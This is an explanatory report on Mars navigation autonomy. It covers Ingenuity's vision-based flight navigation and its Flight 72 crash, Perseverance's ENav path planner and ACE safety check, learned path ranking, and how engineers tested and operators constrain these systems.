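On bare sand, Opportunity's drivers could point its cameras at the rover's wheel marks, and if tracking still failed, the rover could stop. Ingenuity, a 1.8 kg helicopter that flew on Mars between April 2021 and January 2024, could do neither, because it made no marks while flying, its navigation camera pointed straight down, and it needed constant corrections to stay upright. In this section, a sparse environment is one with few visual features for the camera to track.

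### What the engineers built it to do

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built Ingenuity to show that a helicopter could fly on Mars. The Perseverance rover carried it there for up to five test flights over 30 days. In *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, Grip, Lam and colleagues describe flights of about a minute and a half, usually at a height of 5 metres. Each flight would start and end in an area that people had already checked for obstacles and slopes. The ground along the way would vary in height by only about half a metre, or 10% of the flight height.

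The landing gear could handle a downward speed of 2 metres per second but a sideways speed of only 0.5. The navigation system therefore had to estimate the helicopter's velocity accurately at touchdown, while an error of a few metres in its position hardly mattered.

The engineers simulated 247 flights with random variations in wind, terrain, surface texture and sensor errors, and the helicopter touched down well within its limits. They also flew the navigation system outdoors on a commercial drone. When they pushed the system beyond its normal operating envelope, its performance declined gradually and predictably, mainly through less accurate position estimates.

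### From moving dots to velocity and heading

Ingenuity measured its acceleration 1,600 times a second and its rotation 3,200 times a second. Adding up these measurements gives an estimate of velocity and position, but small errors accumulate quickly. Ingenuity corrected its estimate of height with a laser that measured the distance to the ground, and its estimate of sideways motion with the camera.

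The camera took 30 images a second. In a base image, the software divided the view into nine tiles and picked up to 28 high-contrast points in each, such as the edges of pebbles. As in Opportunity's visual odometry, it then looked for the same points in the following images, and used any difference from their predicted positions to correct its estimate of the helicopter's motion. About three times a second, the software started again with a new base image.

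A single camera cannot distinguish a small movement close to the ground from a large one high above it. If a helicopter flies at 5 metres per second at a height of 10 metres, a point directly below it drifts through the view at 0.5 radians per second. The drift would be the same at half the height and half the speed. The software needed a distance to every point, but the laser measured only one. The engineers therefore designed the software to treat the ground as a flat plane, so it could calculate the other distances from the helicopter's height and tilt.

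The flat-ground method saved a lot of computation because it tracked just 21 numbers, however many points were in view. Many other methods estimate a separate position for each point, and some work only while the vehicle is moving, which is awkward for a hovering helicopter.

The assumption produces errors on uneven ground. If a patch of ground is one metre higher than assumed, it is 9 metres below the helicopter in the example above, so its points drift faster and the software estimates a speed of about 5.6 metres per second. If the ground is higher only on the left, the points on that side drift backwards faster than those on the right, as they would if the helicopter were turning right. The software then corrects for a turn that never happened, and the helicopter veers off course.

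### Flight 9

After Ingenuity completed its five test flights, NASA kept it flying as a scout for Perseverance. For Flight 9, on 5 July 2021, the team decided to cross Séítah, an area of rocks and sand ripples that would have been difficult for the rover. The route dipped into an eroded crater and continued over slopes before reaching a flat plain. On earlier flights the team had avoided even flying over a crater.

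Before the flight, the team wrote in NASA's *We're Going Big for Flight 9* (2021) that the slopes would make the helicopter's height oscillate by a few metres, which would be harmless that far above the ground. The slopes could also cause heading errors, and the helicopter might land tens of metres off target on rougher ground. The team described the risk as significantly elevated but accepted it, partly because previous flights had gone so well and partly because scientists wanted images of Séítah.

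According to NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors*, the team simulated the flight in detail and made three changes. It slowed the helicopter at the crater, because the earlier a heading error occurs, the larger the position error it can cause by landing. It adjusted navigation software parameters that it had never needed to change before. It also chose a landing area with a radius of 50 metres, much larger than on any earlier flight. Ingenuity flew 625 metres and landed about 47 metres from the centre of that area.

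Delaune (2021), in *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters*, gives the navigation errors for the first 13 flights. Five of them show the range:

| Flight | Distance (m) | Heading error (degrees) | Position error (m) | Position error as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 266 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 2.1% |
| 9 | 625 | 7.8 | 38.5 | 6.2% |
| 11 | 385 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 5.2% |
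| 13 | 210 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.3% |

The 38.5-metre error for Flight 9 differs from NASA's figure of 47 metres, possibly because the first is an error in the estimated position and the second is a distance from the centre of the landing area. Nearly all of the error was sideways, as the team had predicted. An average heading error of about 3.5 degrees over the whole route would account for it.

The safe landing is fairly weak evidence, since it was a single flight that ended only 3 metres inside the edge of the landing area. The accurate prediction is stronger, because it shows the team understood how the software would go wrong on slopes and could leave enough room for the error. Delaune also reports that the velocity estimates stayed accurate and the flight was smooth. As in the outdoor tests, uneven ground had degraded the less important estimate.

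Flight 9 was a good test of how Ingenuity handled the shape of the ground. But it hardly tested what would happen when the ground had too little texture to provide enough points to track, because Séítah had rocks among its many ripples.

The team later corrected the error that Flight 9 had exposed. NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* (2022) reports that in November 2022 the team installed software that used elevation maps of the area to account for hills and could steer the helicopter away from rocks when landing. The maps supplied the height of the ground but no features for the camera to track.

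### Flights 70 to 72

On 22 December 2023, Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of sandy, relatively featureless ground that Ingenuity had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). The width probably mattered because the camera's view from 12 metres up covers roughly 55 by 29 metres of flat ground, so a narrow strip of bare sand would usually leave some rocks in view. The helicopter could also cross a short featureless stretch using only its motion sensors, but not a long one.

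SpaceNews reported on a December 2024 briefing at which the project's engineers described Flights 70 and 71. On Flight 70 the navigation system was "starting to struggle", though its performance was still within the range of earlier flights. On Flight 71 the trouble became bad enough to trigger an emergency landing. Ingenuity hit the ground at a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, which was five times its design limit and gave it 25 times the energy it would have had at that limit. It bounced and ploughed through the sand but showed no sign of damage.

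Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and find out where it was. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the timeline. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. It began to descend 19 seconds after take-off, and about a second later the software could no longer find enough points to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact. The team restored contact the next day, and images that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

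Ingenuity descended 12 metres in about 13 seconds, close to the planned speed of 1 metre per second, so the problem was probably its sideways motion. Without a working camera, even a small error in the estimated tilt can have a large effect on sideways speed. If the helicopter leans by one degree while the software calculates that it is level, Mars's gravity accelerates it sideways at about 0.065 metres per second squared. At that rate, it exceeds the landing gear's limit for sideways speed in just under 8 seconds, and Ingenuity was in the air for about 12 seconds after tracking failed.

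The helicopter's shadow may have made this worse. A team leader at AeroVironment, which helped build Ingenuity, writes in The Space Review's *The ongoing triumph of Ingenuity* that the helicopter may have begun to chase its own shadow during the descent. The software normally discarded points on the shadow because they moved differently from most of the others. On bare sand, however, most of the remaining points could have been on the shadow. The software would then have calculated that the helicopter was not moving sideways, a mistake similar to the one Opportunity's software made with that rover's shadow on sol 235.

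Grip and colleagues explain that Ingenuity had no safe mode in which it could wait for help, because it was unstable without active control and could stay in the air only briefly. It responded to any serious fault by landing immediately. That works well if a computer fails over firm, flat ground, but landing is the most dangerous thing the helicopter can do if its sideways speed is unknown.

### How certain the investigators are

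JPL released a summary of its investigation before the full technical report. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that several scenarios fit the data but that the team considered one the most likely. In that scenario, the lack of surface texture led to a high sideways speed, and Ingenuity hit the slope of a sand ripple hard. The impact made it pitch and roll so quickly that the load on the blades exceeded their design limits, and all four snapped. The resulting vibration tore off the rest of one blade, and the damaged rotors drew so much power that communication failed.

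The evidence is strongest for the start of this sequence. Data sent during the flight show that the software ran out of points to track, and photographs show that the landing gear ploughed through the sand, as it had on Flight 71. The evidence about the blades is less direct. Officials first thought the blades had struck the ground, but all four broke about a third of the way from the tip, where structural analysis had found a weak point, so the investigators concluded that bending had broken them.

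The order of events around touchdown is unclear. SpaceNews reports that wear over time or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 may have weakened the blades, which could then have broken just before the landing. Live Science's *Ingenuity helicopter's final images reveal fatal rotor damage* says that contact ended about a metre above the ground, so there may be no data from the impact.

Slopes may have contributed in two ways. In the most likely scenario, the slope of the ripple helped to tip the helicopter at touchdown. At the briefing, Grip also said that the bland terrain had degraded the navigation "possibly in combination with high local slopes". This could have happened if the software discarded points that were too far from a single flat plane. On pebbly ground it would still have had enough points left, but on steep, bare ripples it might have discarded some of the few it had. Because the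 terrain was steep as well as bare, Flight 72 is not a pure test of featureless ground.

### Whether the record counts as successful transfer

NASA planned five flights for Ingenuity, but it made 72 and flew more than 30 times farther in total than planned. Its engineers designed it for flights of up to 300 metres, and its longest was 704 metres. It also kept working through a Martian winter and over hills that its original software could not represent. This counts as successful transfer, and the mission would have ended after a month if the team had refused to go beyond the original operating limits.

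But the team chose each route and landing area, simulated difficult flights, and rewrote the software when they found a weakness. The flight record is therefore evidence about the helicopter and its operators together, and it would be a mistake to expect the same from a system operating without that support.

The number of successful flights, like the number of Opportunity's ripple crossings, was little help in predicting failure. Even 70 flawless flights would have left a failure risk of up to about 4% on the next similar flight, at 95% confidence, and the next flights were not similar. Most of the earlier flights were over ground with enough features to track, so they provided little evidence about flying over ground with too few, just as the training data in the texture example could not be used to find the correct threshold.

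A count of successful flights can hide signs of trouble. Scientific American's *NASA's Plans for Next-Generation Mars Helicopters Are Up in the Air* credits Ingenuity with 71 successful flights, including the one that landed at five times the sideways speed the helicopter was designed for. The condition of the navigation system was more informative than the count. It was already deteriorating on Flight 70, and by Flight 71 the deterioration had affected the velocity estimate.

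The general problem was also known before Ingenuity launched. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes regions without enough visual texture as common on Mars and gives Opportunity's plain as an example. It proposes letting the rover choose where to point its cameras, which Ingenuity could not do.

It is harder to say what the team should have done after Flight 71. The helicopter was already on the bland ground, so any flight had to take off from there. A vertical hop looks like the most cautious choice because it is short and needs almost no navigation, but it guaranteed a landing on the same ripples. A longer flight to rockier ground might have ended better, but the helicopter might also have crashed on the way, so the only safe option was to stop flying.

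The AeroVironment team leader asked colleagues whether Ingenuity should retire somewhere picturesque or keep flying until it encountered something it could not handle. The overwhelming majority wanted to keep flying, because the helicopter's purpose was to teach engineers about flight on Mars. They could accept losing it after 72 flights, but losing a helicopter that carried people or expensive instruments would not be acceptable.

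### Navigation for bland ground

Much of the later research addresses the shape of the ground. Delaune describes a design for a larger helicopter that joins neighbouring points into triangles and assumes only that the triangle under the laser is flat. The measured distance to that triangle sets the scale for the rest, and the method worked in outdoor flights over uneven surfaces. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) also drops the flat-ground assumption, and notes that Ingenuity's method needs an accurate horizontal position before it can calculate distances to uneven ground. An elevation map is therefore less useful when the helicopter has lost track of its position. These designs would have made Flight 9 easier, but they still need points to track.

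The investigation recommended navigation that works over terrain with few features, and JPL has begun to test it. In 2025 its engineers flew three research drones over bare dunes in Death Valley and the Mojave Desert, as JPL's *NASA Tests Drones in Death Valley, Preps for Martian Sands and Skies* (2025) reports. Early results show how different camera filters help the drones track the ground. If a filter brings out contrast that an ordinary camera misses, the software has more features to track in the same sand.

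These flights also test the software on the kind of ground where Ingenuity failed, although Martian sand may look different from Californian sand. JPL is working towards December 2028, when its SkyFall mission is due to carry three more helicopters to Mars.

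## How Perseverance's self-driving was designed and tested before use

Unlike Ingenuity, the Perseverance rover can stop and wait for instructions, and its engineers designed the self-driving software to rely on this. The rover drives itself only where the software can verify that the shape of the ground is safe, and otherwise it stops. The engineers did most of this work before the landing in February 2021, for a crater that no spacecraft had visited and that had more rocks than any earlier rover's landing site. In this section, a rich environment has many rocks and a sparse one has few.

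Perseverance's self-driving software, Enhanced AutoNav (ENav), uses rules that people wrote by hand. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), it handled about 90% of 32.1 km of driving.

### The planning cycle

ENav plans a few metres ahead and then repeats the process after each short step. McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, and Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022), in *MLNav*, describe the cycle:

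1. The rover takes a pair of images with two cameras on its mast. A second computer compares them to calculate the distance to points on the ground.
2. ENav adds these points to a height map, a grid that records the height of the ground in each cell. Visual odometry runs at every step, so the new measurements line up with the old ones.
3. ENav lists candidate paths. In one standard configuration, each path starts with one of 14 turns on the spot, followed by two 3-metre arcs with 11 possible curvatures each, which makes 1,694 paths.
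4. It ranks the paths by the estimated time to reach the goal, with a penalty for rough ground.
5. Starting from the top of the list, it checks whether the rover could follow each path safely. It stops once it has found a safe path and used up a set number of checks, then picks the best safe path so far.

The ranking matters because the checks are slow. ENav checks a path every 25 cm, and each check takes about 12 milliseconds on a processor like the rover's. Even if the software reused results where paths overlap, checking all 1,694 paths would require about 22,000 checks and take more than four minutes. The rover drives a 1-metre step in about 24 seconds, and ENav is supposed to have the next step ready by then. If the top-ranked paths all fail, the rover may have to stop while ENav checks lower-ranked ones. If no path passes, the drive ends and people on Earth choose the route.

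Because ENav plans while the rover is moving, the newest measurements in the height map come from two steps before the one it is planning. ENav therefore checks the chosen path again just before the rover drives it, using a fresher estimate of the rover's position.

### Bounding the rover's position on uneven ground

The safety check is called Approximate Clearance Evaluation, or ACE. Calculating exactly how the rover's six wheels and jointed suspension will settle on rough ground takes many rounds of approximation, which is too slow for its computer. ACE instead calculates the worst ways the rover could settle. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Matheron and colleagues, 2018) explains the method.

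ACE first draws a box on the map for each wheel, large enough to contain every place where that wheel could touch the ground. It finds the lowest and highest ground in each box, then uses these heights to work out the rover's most extreme positions. Each side has three wheels, and each wheel can be at its lowest or highest, so there are eight combinations. ACE rejects the position if any of four quantities could exceed its limit: the clearance under the rover's belly, its tilt, the angles of its suspension, and wheel drop, which is the difference between the highest and lowest ground in a wheel's box.

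An imaginary vehicle with one wheel on each side, 2 metres apart, shows how the bounds work. Its sideways tilt follows from:

sin(tilt) = (height of left wheel − height of right wheel) / distance between wheels

Suppose the ground height ranges from 0 to 20 cm in the left wheel's box and from 0 to 10 cm in the right wheel's box. The largest tilt to the right is 5.7 degrees, with the left wheel at 20 cm and the right wheel at 0. The largest tilt to the left is 2.9 degrees. If the limit were 5 degrees, ACE would reject this position, even though the left wheel might miss the high spot and leave the vehicle level.

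The belly calculation is even more cautious. Suppose the belly is 1 metre wide and 60 cm above the wheels' contact points, with a 40 cm rock underneath. The clearance is smallest, at 20 cm, when both wheels are at 0. But ACE combines the lowest possible body height with the largest possible tilt, which would bring one edge of the belly about 5 cm lower, so its lower bound on the clearance is about 15 cm. The two extremes cannot occur together here, because the vehicle is level when both wheels are at 0. Combining them makes the result less accurate, but it keeps the calculation fast and ensures that it always takes the same time.

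On perfectly flat ground, the lowest and highest points in each box are the same, so ACE's answer is exact. Ground with fewer rocks is easier for ACE, and engineers can see this from the formulas without running a test.

By contrast, GESTALT, the older software on Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, treated the rover as a disc and kept the whole disc away from obstacles, so the rover could not straddle a rock that would have fitted under its belly. Its designers also had to set its hazard scores for the worst terrain. According to Otsu and colleagues, this made it too cautious on nearly flat ground, where rovers spend most of their time. The robot that added the tightest possible imaginary obstacles around itself had a similar problem in open space.

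The rover may not follow its planned path exactly, so ENav enlarges the wheel boxes using a model that estimates slip from the slope of the ground. The boxes also grow along the path, because the rover's position becomes less certain the further it drives.

### Two kinds of error and unseen ground

If ACE rejects a safe path, the rover may have to take a detour or stop driving, but accepting an unsafe path could end the mission because nobody can repair the rover. If a stopped drive wastes one sol and losing the rover would mean losing 1,000 sols of future work, then 1,000 needless stops are as bad as one missed hazard. Otsu and colleagues therefore call the first mistake acceptable and the second unacceptable.

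Too much caution still defeats the purpose of self-driving. In a simulation, a rover headed for a goal 20 metres away on flat ground with randomly placed rocks, using 20 maps for each density of rock. The simulation compared a version of GESTALT's method with ACE and with an exact calculation that would be too slow for a real rover. The table shows how much further the rover drove than the straight-line distance.

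| Share of ground covered by rocks | GESTALT's method | ACE | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 15% | never reached the goal | 12% | almost 0 |
| 20% | never reached the goal | 33% | 3% |

When rocks covered 10% of the ground, GESTALT's method reached the goal on only 40% of the maps. ACE reached it on at least 95% of maps with up to 15% rock cover, but on far fewer at 20%. Rocks cover less than 15% of the ground in most of Jezero Crater, where Perseverance landed, so Otsu and colleagues judged ACE good enough for most of the route.

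ACE cannot calculate bounds for ground the cameras have not seen, such as the ground behind a rock, because it has no height measurements there. That ground might be level or might drop away, so ENav rejects any path that would put a wheel on it. JPL's *Computer Simulation of Perseverance's First Autonav Drive* (2021), an animation made from the rover's data, shows ENav rejecting paths because of wheel drop, insufficient belly clearance or unknown terrain.

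Filling the gaps in the map with the average height of their surroundings instead would be dangerous, because the unseen ground would then be the smoothest on the map and ACE would rate it as the safest. The image alarms that rated blank pictures as the most normal had the same flaw.

### Simulated terrain

The engineers had only coarse orbital images of Jezero, so they tested ENav on computer-generated terrain. *A ROS-based Simulator for Testing the Enhanced Autonomous Navigation* (Toupet, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator the team built before most of the rover's other driving software existed. It produces varied terrain resembling the candidate landing sites, models the rover's motion and slip, and generates the measurements its cameras would provide. The team wrote ENav in the rover's programming language so they could move the same code onto the rover later.

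The engineers also used Monte Carlo testing, running many simulations with randomly drawn conditions. This resembles domain randomisation, but they were testing a fixed program instead of training a network. Daftry and colleagues tested ENav on 1,500 simulated terrains with different slopes and rock densities. They classed terrain as benign if its slope was under 15 degrees and rocks covered no more than 7% of it, and as complex otherwise.

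| Measure | Meaning | Benign | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Runs that reached the goal in time without breaking a safety limit | 100% | 69.9% |
| Path inefficiency | Extra distance compared with a straight line | 4.4% | 25.4% |
| Collision checks | Average number of ACE checks per planning cycle | 275 | 377 |
| Overthink rate | Planning cycles that needed more than 275 checks | 5.3% | 20% |

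ENav failed on nearly a third of the complex terrains, but only by timing out or finding no path. The rover never broke a safety limit. As with Opportunity's ripple crossings, the absence of violations does not rule out risk, which here could be up to about 0.2% per run at 95% confidence. The case for ENav's safety therefore has to rest mostly on ACE's worst-case calculation, which does not depend on how often a particular arrangement of rocks appeared in testing.

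### Tests on Earth

The accuracy of ACE's bounds depends on the height map, and maps made from real camera images always contain some error. Otsu and colleagues drove Athena, a test rover about the size of Opportunity, for 130 metres over slopes in JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor test area. The rover's true position was within ACE's bounds in 98.74% of measurements. The worst errors were about 3 degrees of tilt and 1.2 cm of clearance.

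The team then widened the range of heights in each wheel box by 15 mm in both directions, roughly the largest error in the measured heights. With this margin, every measurement from the same drives fell within the bounds. This is good evidence that camera errors caused the violations, but weaker evidence that 15 mm is enough elsewhere, because the team tested the margin on the data that had revealed the problem.

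Engineers ran a longer campaign with Scarecrow, a test rover with a suspension like Perseverance's. It had about a third of Perseverance's mass, so its wheels pressed on the ground about as hard as Perseverance's would on Mars. Over 42 days, the engineers drove it across slopes of up to 30 degrees and ground with 15% rock cover. The results were mostly qualitative, because Scarecrow moves at 4 cm per second, so one run could take half an hour, and the engineers kept changing the software between runs. By the end, the rover could reliably cross about 40 metres of dense rocks without hitting its belly.

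Scarecrow's suspension angles also occasionally went outside ACE's bounds. To find out why, the team ran ACE in simulation with a perfect height map and saw no violations. When they added simulated camera errors, violations were about as frequent and as large as in the yard. Although the simulator could not predict conditions on Mars, it helped here by letting the engineers change one cause at a time.

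Tyler Del Sesto, who worked on the software for seven years, used to think the test obstacles in the Mars Yard were sometimes excessive. He changed his mind after the rover crossed a boulder field much denser than anything it had encountered before, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023).

Testing continued after the landing with a series of short drives. For the last of these, on sol 122, the team put the goal about 30 metres away behind a rock, so the rover could not drive straight to it. ENav steered around the rock and completed the drive.

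### Hazards that no test measured

The simulator's main weakness was that its makers did not know what the ground at Jezero was like. They scattered rocks using a formula based on other parts of Mars, and real rocks might have clustered differently. That would have changed how often ENav found a path, but ACE would still have checked the actual rocks in front of the rover. Uncertainty about the soil was more serious. The simulator modeled wheel slip, but Opportunity's drivers had found slip extremely hard to predict on mixed ground. Scarecrow's low weight solved only part of the problem, because the sand under its wheels still had its full Earth weight.

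Tests can also omit a hazard because nobody thought to look for it. Early in Curiosity's mission, small, sharp rocks began to punch holes in its wheels. Jennifer Trosper, then Perseverance's project manager, explains in JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover ‘Takes the Wheel’* (2021) that Curiosity's self-driving software did not avoid these rocks, and that the rover could not use the software because of the wheel damage. Curiosity had driven itself for only about 6% of its distance when Daftry and colleagues wrote.

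More simulated runs would not necessarily have revealed the problem. A small, pointed rock barely tilts a rover and fits easily under its belly, so software that looks for large obstacles treats it as harmless. If a simulator models only collisions and tilt, a run that would have ruined the wheels counts as a success. ACE's four checks do not measure sharpness either. Perseverance's redesigned wheels provide the protection. They are slightly larger and narrower, with 48 gently curved treads instead of 24 chevron-shaped ones.

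### Learned path ranking under a fixed safety check

ENav's ranking barely reflects how likely a path is to pass ACE, so on rocky ground ENav can waste hundreds of checks on paths that fail. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) proposed two better rankings, one of them learned, and kept ACE as the safety check. MLNav develops the learned version.

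MLNav uses a neural network to predict from the height map how likely the rover is to fail ACE's checks at each point and in each of eight headings. Daftry and colleagues trained it on 9,500 height maps from simulated terrain, using ACE's results as the correct answers. It was 95.1% accurate on 2,500 other simulated maps. MLNav adds these predictions to the ranking of paths, but the rover may follow a path only if ACE accepts it. If the network wrongly favours a dangerous path, ACE rejects it and the rover loses a little time. The rover may also take a longer route or stop if the network ranks a safe path too low.

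This arrangement avoids the main difficulty with using learned competence in unfamiliar places. The network may do badly on terrain its training did not cover, but its errors cannot make the rover accept a path that ACE would reject. ACE still fails to detect some hazards, so it would not stop the network from sending the rover towards soft, smooth sand.

The results on complex terrain come from several versions:

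| Version | Success rate | Checks per cycle | Path inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENav | 69.9% | 377 | 25.4% |
| ENav, stopping at the first safe path | 69.0% | 216 | 22.1% |
| Learned ranking | 72.5% | 283 | 20.4% |
| Learned ranking, stopping at the first safe path | 69.3% | 90 | 19.5% |
| Same, with a new set of candidate paths | 78.8% | 317 | 17.6% |

The best-known result is the rise in success from 69.9% to 78.8%, but the last version combined the network with a different set of paths, made of arcs 1, 2 and 3 metres long. With the original paths, the learned ranking raised success to 72.5%, a difference Daftry and colleagues consider within the margin of error. They did not test the new paths with ENav's own ranking, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the network. They argue that the network saved enough checks to make a more complicated set of paths practical.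 When they extended the paths from 6 to 9 metres to look further ahead, success fell to 59.9%, probably because errors in measured height and slip grow with distance.

The researchers also compared MLNav with ENav in simulation on the terrain of two real Perseverance drives, rebuilt from the rover's images. The average number of checks fell from 271 with ENav to 28.3 with MLNav on sol 178, nearly a tenfold cut, and from 284 to 42.7 on sol 122. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, because the network had trained only on synthetic terrain. But ENav normally makes at least 275 checks per cycle even after it finds a safe path, while MLNav stopped at the first safe path. On benign synthetic terrain, removing that minimum reduced ENav's average from 275 to 74, and adding the learned ranking reduced it further to 39. Much of the tenfold cut therefore probably came from the change in stopping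 rule. Both real drives also counted as benign, so they could not show whether MLNav finds paths on difficult Martian terrain where ENav fails.

No published account reports that MLNav has driven a rover on Mars. *MLNav* (Ono, Daftry and colleagues, 2021), a poster on the project, describes it as a technology for future rovers. The 2022 paper names a test rover on Earth as the next step. The network took 125 milliseconds per map on a small modern computer that was chosen to represent future space hardware and is much more powerful than Perseverance's processor.

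More recent work uses learning to predict slip, which ACE leaves out. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on images and slip measurements from 45 km of Perseverance's driving. The model predicts a range of slip for each patch of ground and scores the patch by the middle prediction or the width of the range, whichever is larger. If the middle prediction is 10% but the range runs from 5% to 65%, the patch scores 60%. Uncertain ground therefore counts against a path, as unseen ground does in ENav. The model's AUROC was 0.874 on Martian data kept out of training.

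The training data had few examples of high slip, partly because the drivers and ENav had tried to avoid ground that looked bad. To compensate, Chiu and colleagues trained the model to rank patches by slip and used the avoided rocks and ripples as examples of bad ground. They combined its predictions with ENav's hazard map on a test rover on Earth, but have not used the model on Mars.

In two demonstrations in December 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned by generative AI. Engineers first tested the commands on a detailed digital copy of the rover, according to the Space.com article *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars*.

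### Staged testing of the onboard planner

Perseverance's onboard planner, which decides when the rover does each daily activity, went through more stages before use. Earlier rovers followed fixed timetables that allowed generous time for each task, and they often sat idle when a task finished early. The planner can move activities earlier or later, wake the rover or put it to sleep, and switch on heaters. A mistake could drain the battery or leave a motor too cold to use.

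Small differences in temperature or timing can change the planner's schedule, so engineers could not test every possible schedule and instead tested one capability at a time. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, gives an example in which an engineer deliberately made an activity fail. The planner had to cancel the activity that depended on it but still carry out the later ones. The tests for the first release covered 154 requirements and revealed 57 anomalies, which the team resolved with software fixes or new rules for operators.

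Each test setup replaced more of the simulation with real equipment:

| Test setup | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight simulator | Planner software | Everything else |
| Workstation | All the rover's software | Computer and other hardware |
| Computer testbed | Software and flight computer | Battery, heating, mechanisms and instruments |
| Twin rover on Earth | Whole rover | Nothing |

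*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes the last steps before the planner went into daily use. Between May and July 2023, the team tried basic functions on Mars in three short trials called "toe-dips". They held a final rehearsal on the twin rover in August, and the planner took over daily operations on 5 October. The first release mainly saved energy for later sols. The team held back the ability to use that energy for extra activities until a second release.

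The planner's engineers dropped formal Monte Carlo testing because they had about 500 sols of real plans from Mars, along with records of temperatures, battery charge and how long activities took. They converted some of these plans for the new software and ran them in simulation. Reich and Chien say that Monte Carlo testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing, when no such records existed. ENav's engineers had no such records either, so they had to generate their own terrain.

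By 29 January 2025, the planner had run 257 plans covering 429 sols. Six anomalies appeared on Mars despite the testing, but none forced the team to return to fixed timetables. The team could still do so, and had in late 2023 while the Sun was between Earth and Mars.

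## How operators limit Perseverance's self-driving on Mars

Before Perseverance drives itself, operators decide which ground it may cross and how long it may drive. They relied on these decisions most heavily in the Rapid Traverse Campaign of March and April 2022, when the rover drove 5,063 metres in 31 sols, further than in its previous 13 months on Mars. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues report in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that the self-driving software planned 94.8% of that distance. Self-driving had made up less than 7% of the three previous rovers' driving. In this section, a sparse environment means ground with few rocks, outcrops or sand ripples.

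### The longer route

The rover was heading for the remains of an ancient river delta, 2.4 km away in a straight line. Séítah, the area of ripples and outcrops that Ingenuity had crossed on Flight 9, lay in between. The planners chose to send the rover around Séítah's northern side rather than through it. That route was 4.8 km long, but it was sparser and crossed the kind of ground that the software had already handled.

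The software would have worked poorly in Séítah. Sand features can leave gaps in the height map, and ENav rejects any path over ground it has not measured. Dense rocks and outcrops also make its cautious safety check reject more paths. The planners expected 200 to 250 metres of progress per sol on the long route, but less than 50 metres on many sols in Séítah. At 200 metres per sol, the long route takes 24 sols of driving. The rover would have had to average 100 metres per sol on the direct route to match that, and at 50 metres per sol it would have taken 48 sols.

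Before the campaign, the planners forecast 22 drives averaging 218 metres of progress. The rover needed 24, averaging 201 metres. This is good evidence that the team could predict how well the software would perform on ground similar to that of earlier drives. The forecast for Séítah remains untested, because the rover never took the direct route.

### Marking hazards that have no shape

ENav uses only the shape of the ground, so it can't distinguish soft sand from firm ground of the same shape. The rover's human drivers therefore draw keep-out zones around possible sand traps. They also use the zones to protect things from the rover, such as scientific targets, sample tubes and the helicopter. Keep-in zones mark areas the rover must stay inside, and it ends its drive if it leaves one.

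For long drives, people draw these zones on maps made from orbital images. The maps for this campaign typically had a resolution of 30 to 60 cm per pixel. A ripple like Purgatory, which was 2.5 metres wide, would span about four to eight pixels. A person could probably still see it, but soft sand without ripples might look like any other smooth ground.

The rover also has to know where it is on the map. Verma, Nash and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover*, explain how it allows for errors in its position. Its uncertainty starts at zero when people locate it on the map, then grows as it drives. With the usual settings:

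uncertainty = 5% of distance with working visual odometry + 50% of distance without it

The rover enlarges every keep-out zone and shrinks every keep-in zone by this amount. On earlier missions, drivers had to estimate the worst error at each zone and enlarge the zone by hand.

The table shows how a 60-metre gap between two keep-out zones narrows. Each zone grows into the gap by the uncertainty, so the gap narrows by twice that amount.

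| Distance driven | Gap left if visual odometry always works | Gap left if it fails for 10% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 50 m | 41 m |
| 300 m | 30 m | 3 m |
| 500 m | 10 m | none |
| 600 m | none | none |

This rule makes the rover more cautious on bare ground, where visual odometry is more likely to fail. Opportunity's software had no comparable rule.

The drivers can also plan around the growing uncertainty in the rover's position. In NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive*, Vandi Verma, the chief engineer for the rover's robotic operations, describes a three-sol drive in February 2022 in which corridors could shrink by tens of metres. People then located the rover again and reset its uncertainty to zero, and the team planned the next drive for a single sol, which made the corridors easier to get through.

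### Sunlight and waypoints

The navigation cameras have a 90-degree field of view, and a low Sun within it can cause errors in the height map. The team therefore generally drives the rover only when the Sun is high. The motors and cameras also have to be warm enough, which usually delays the start until late morning, and the rover generally has to stop while it communicates with Earth or with a spacecraft in orbit. As a result, the team never planned more than four and a quarter hours of driving in a sol. The low Sun set the time limit for 8 of the campaign's 24 drives, and communication sessions set it for 14.

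People also chose waypoints no more than about 120 metres apart, which divided the route into straight legs. ENav looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). It can therefore steer around a rock, but it can't detect that a valley is a dead end, so it relies on the waypoints to avoid one.

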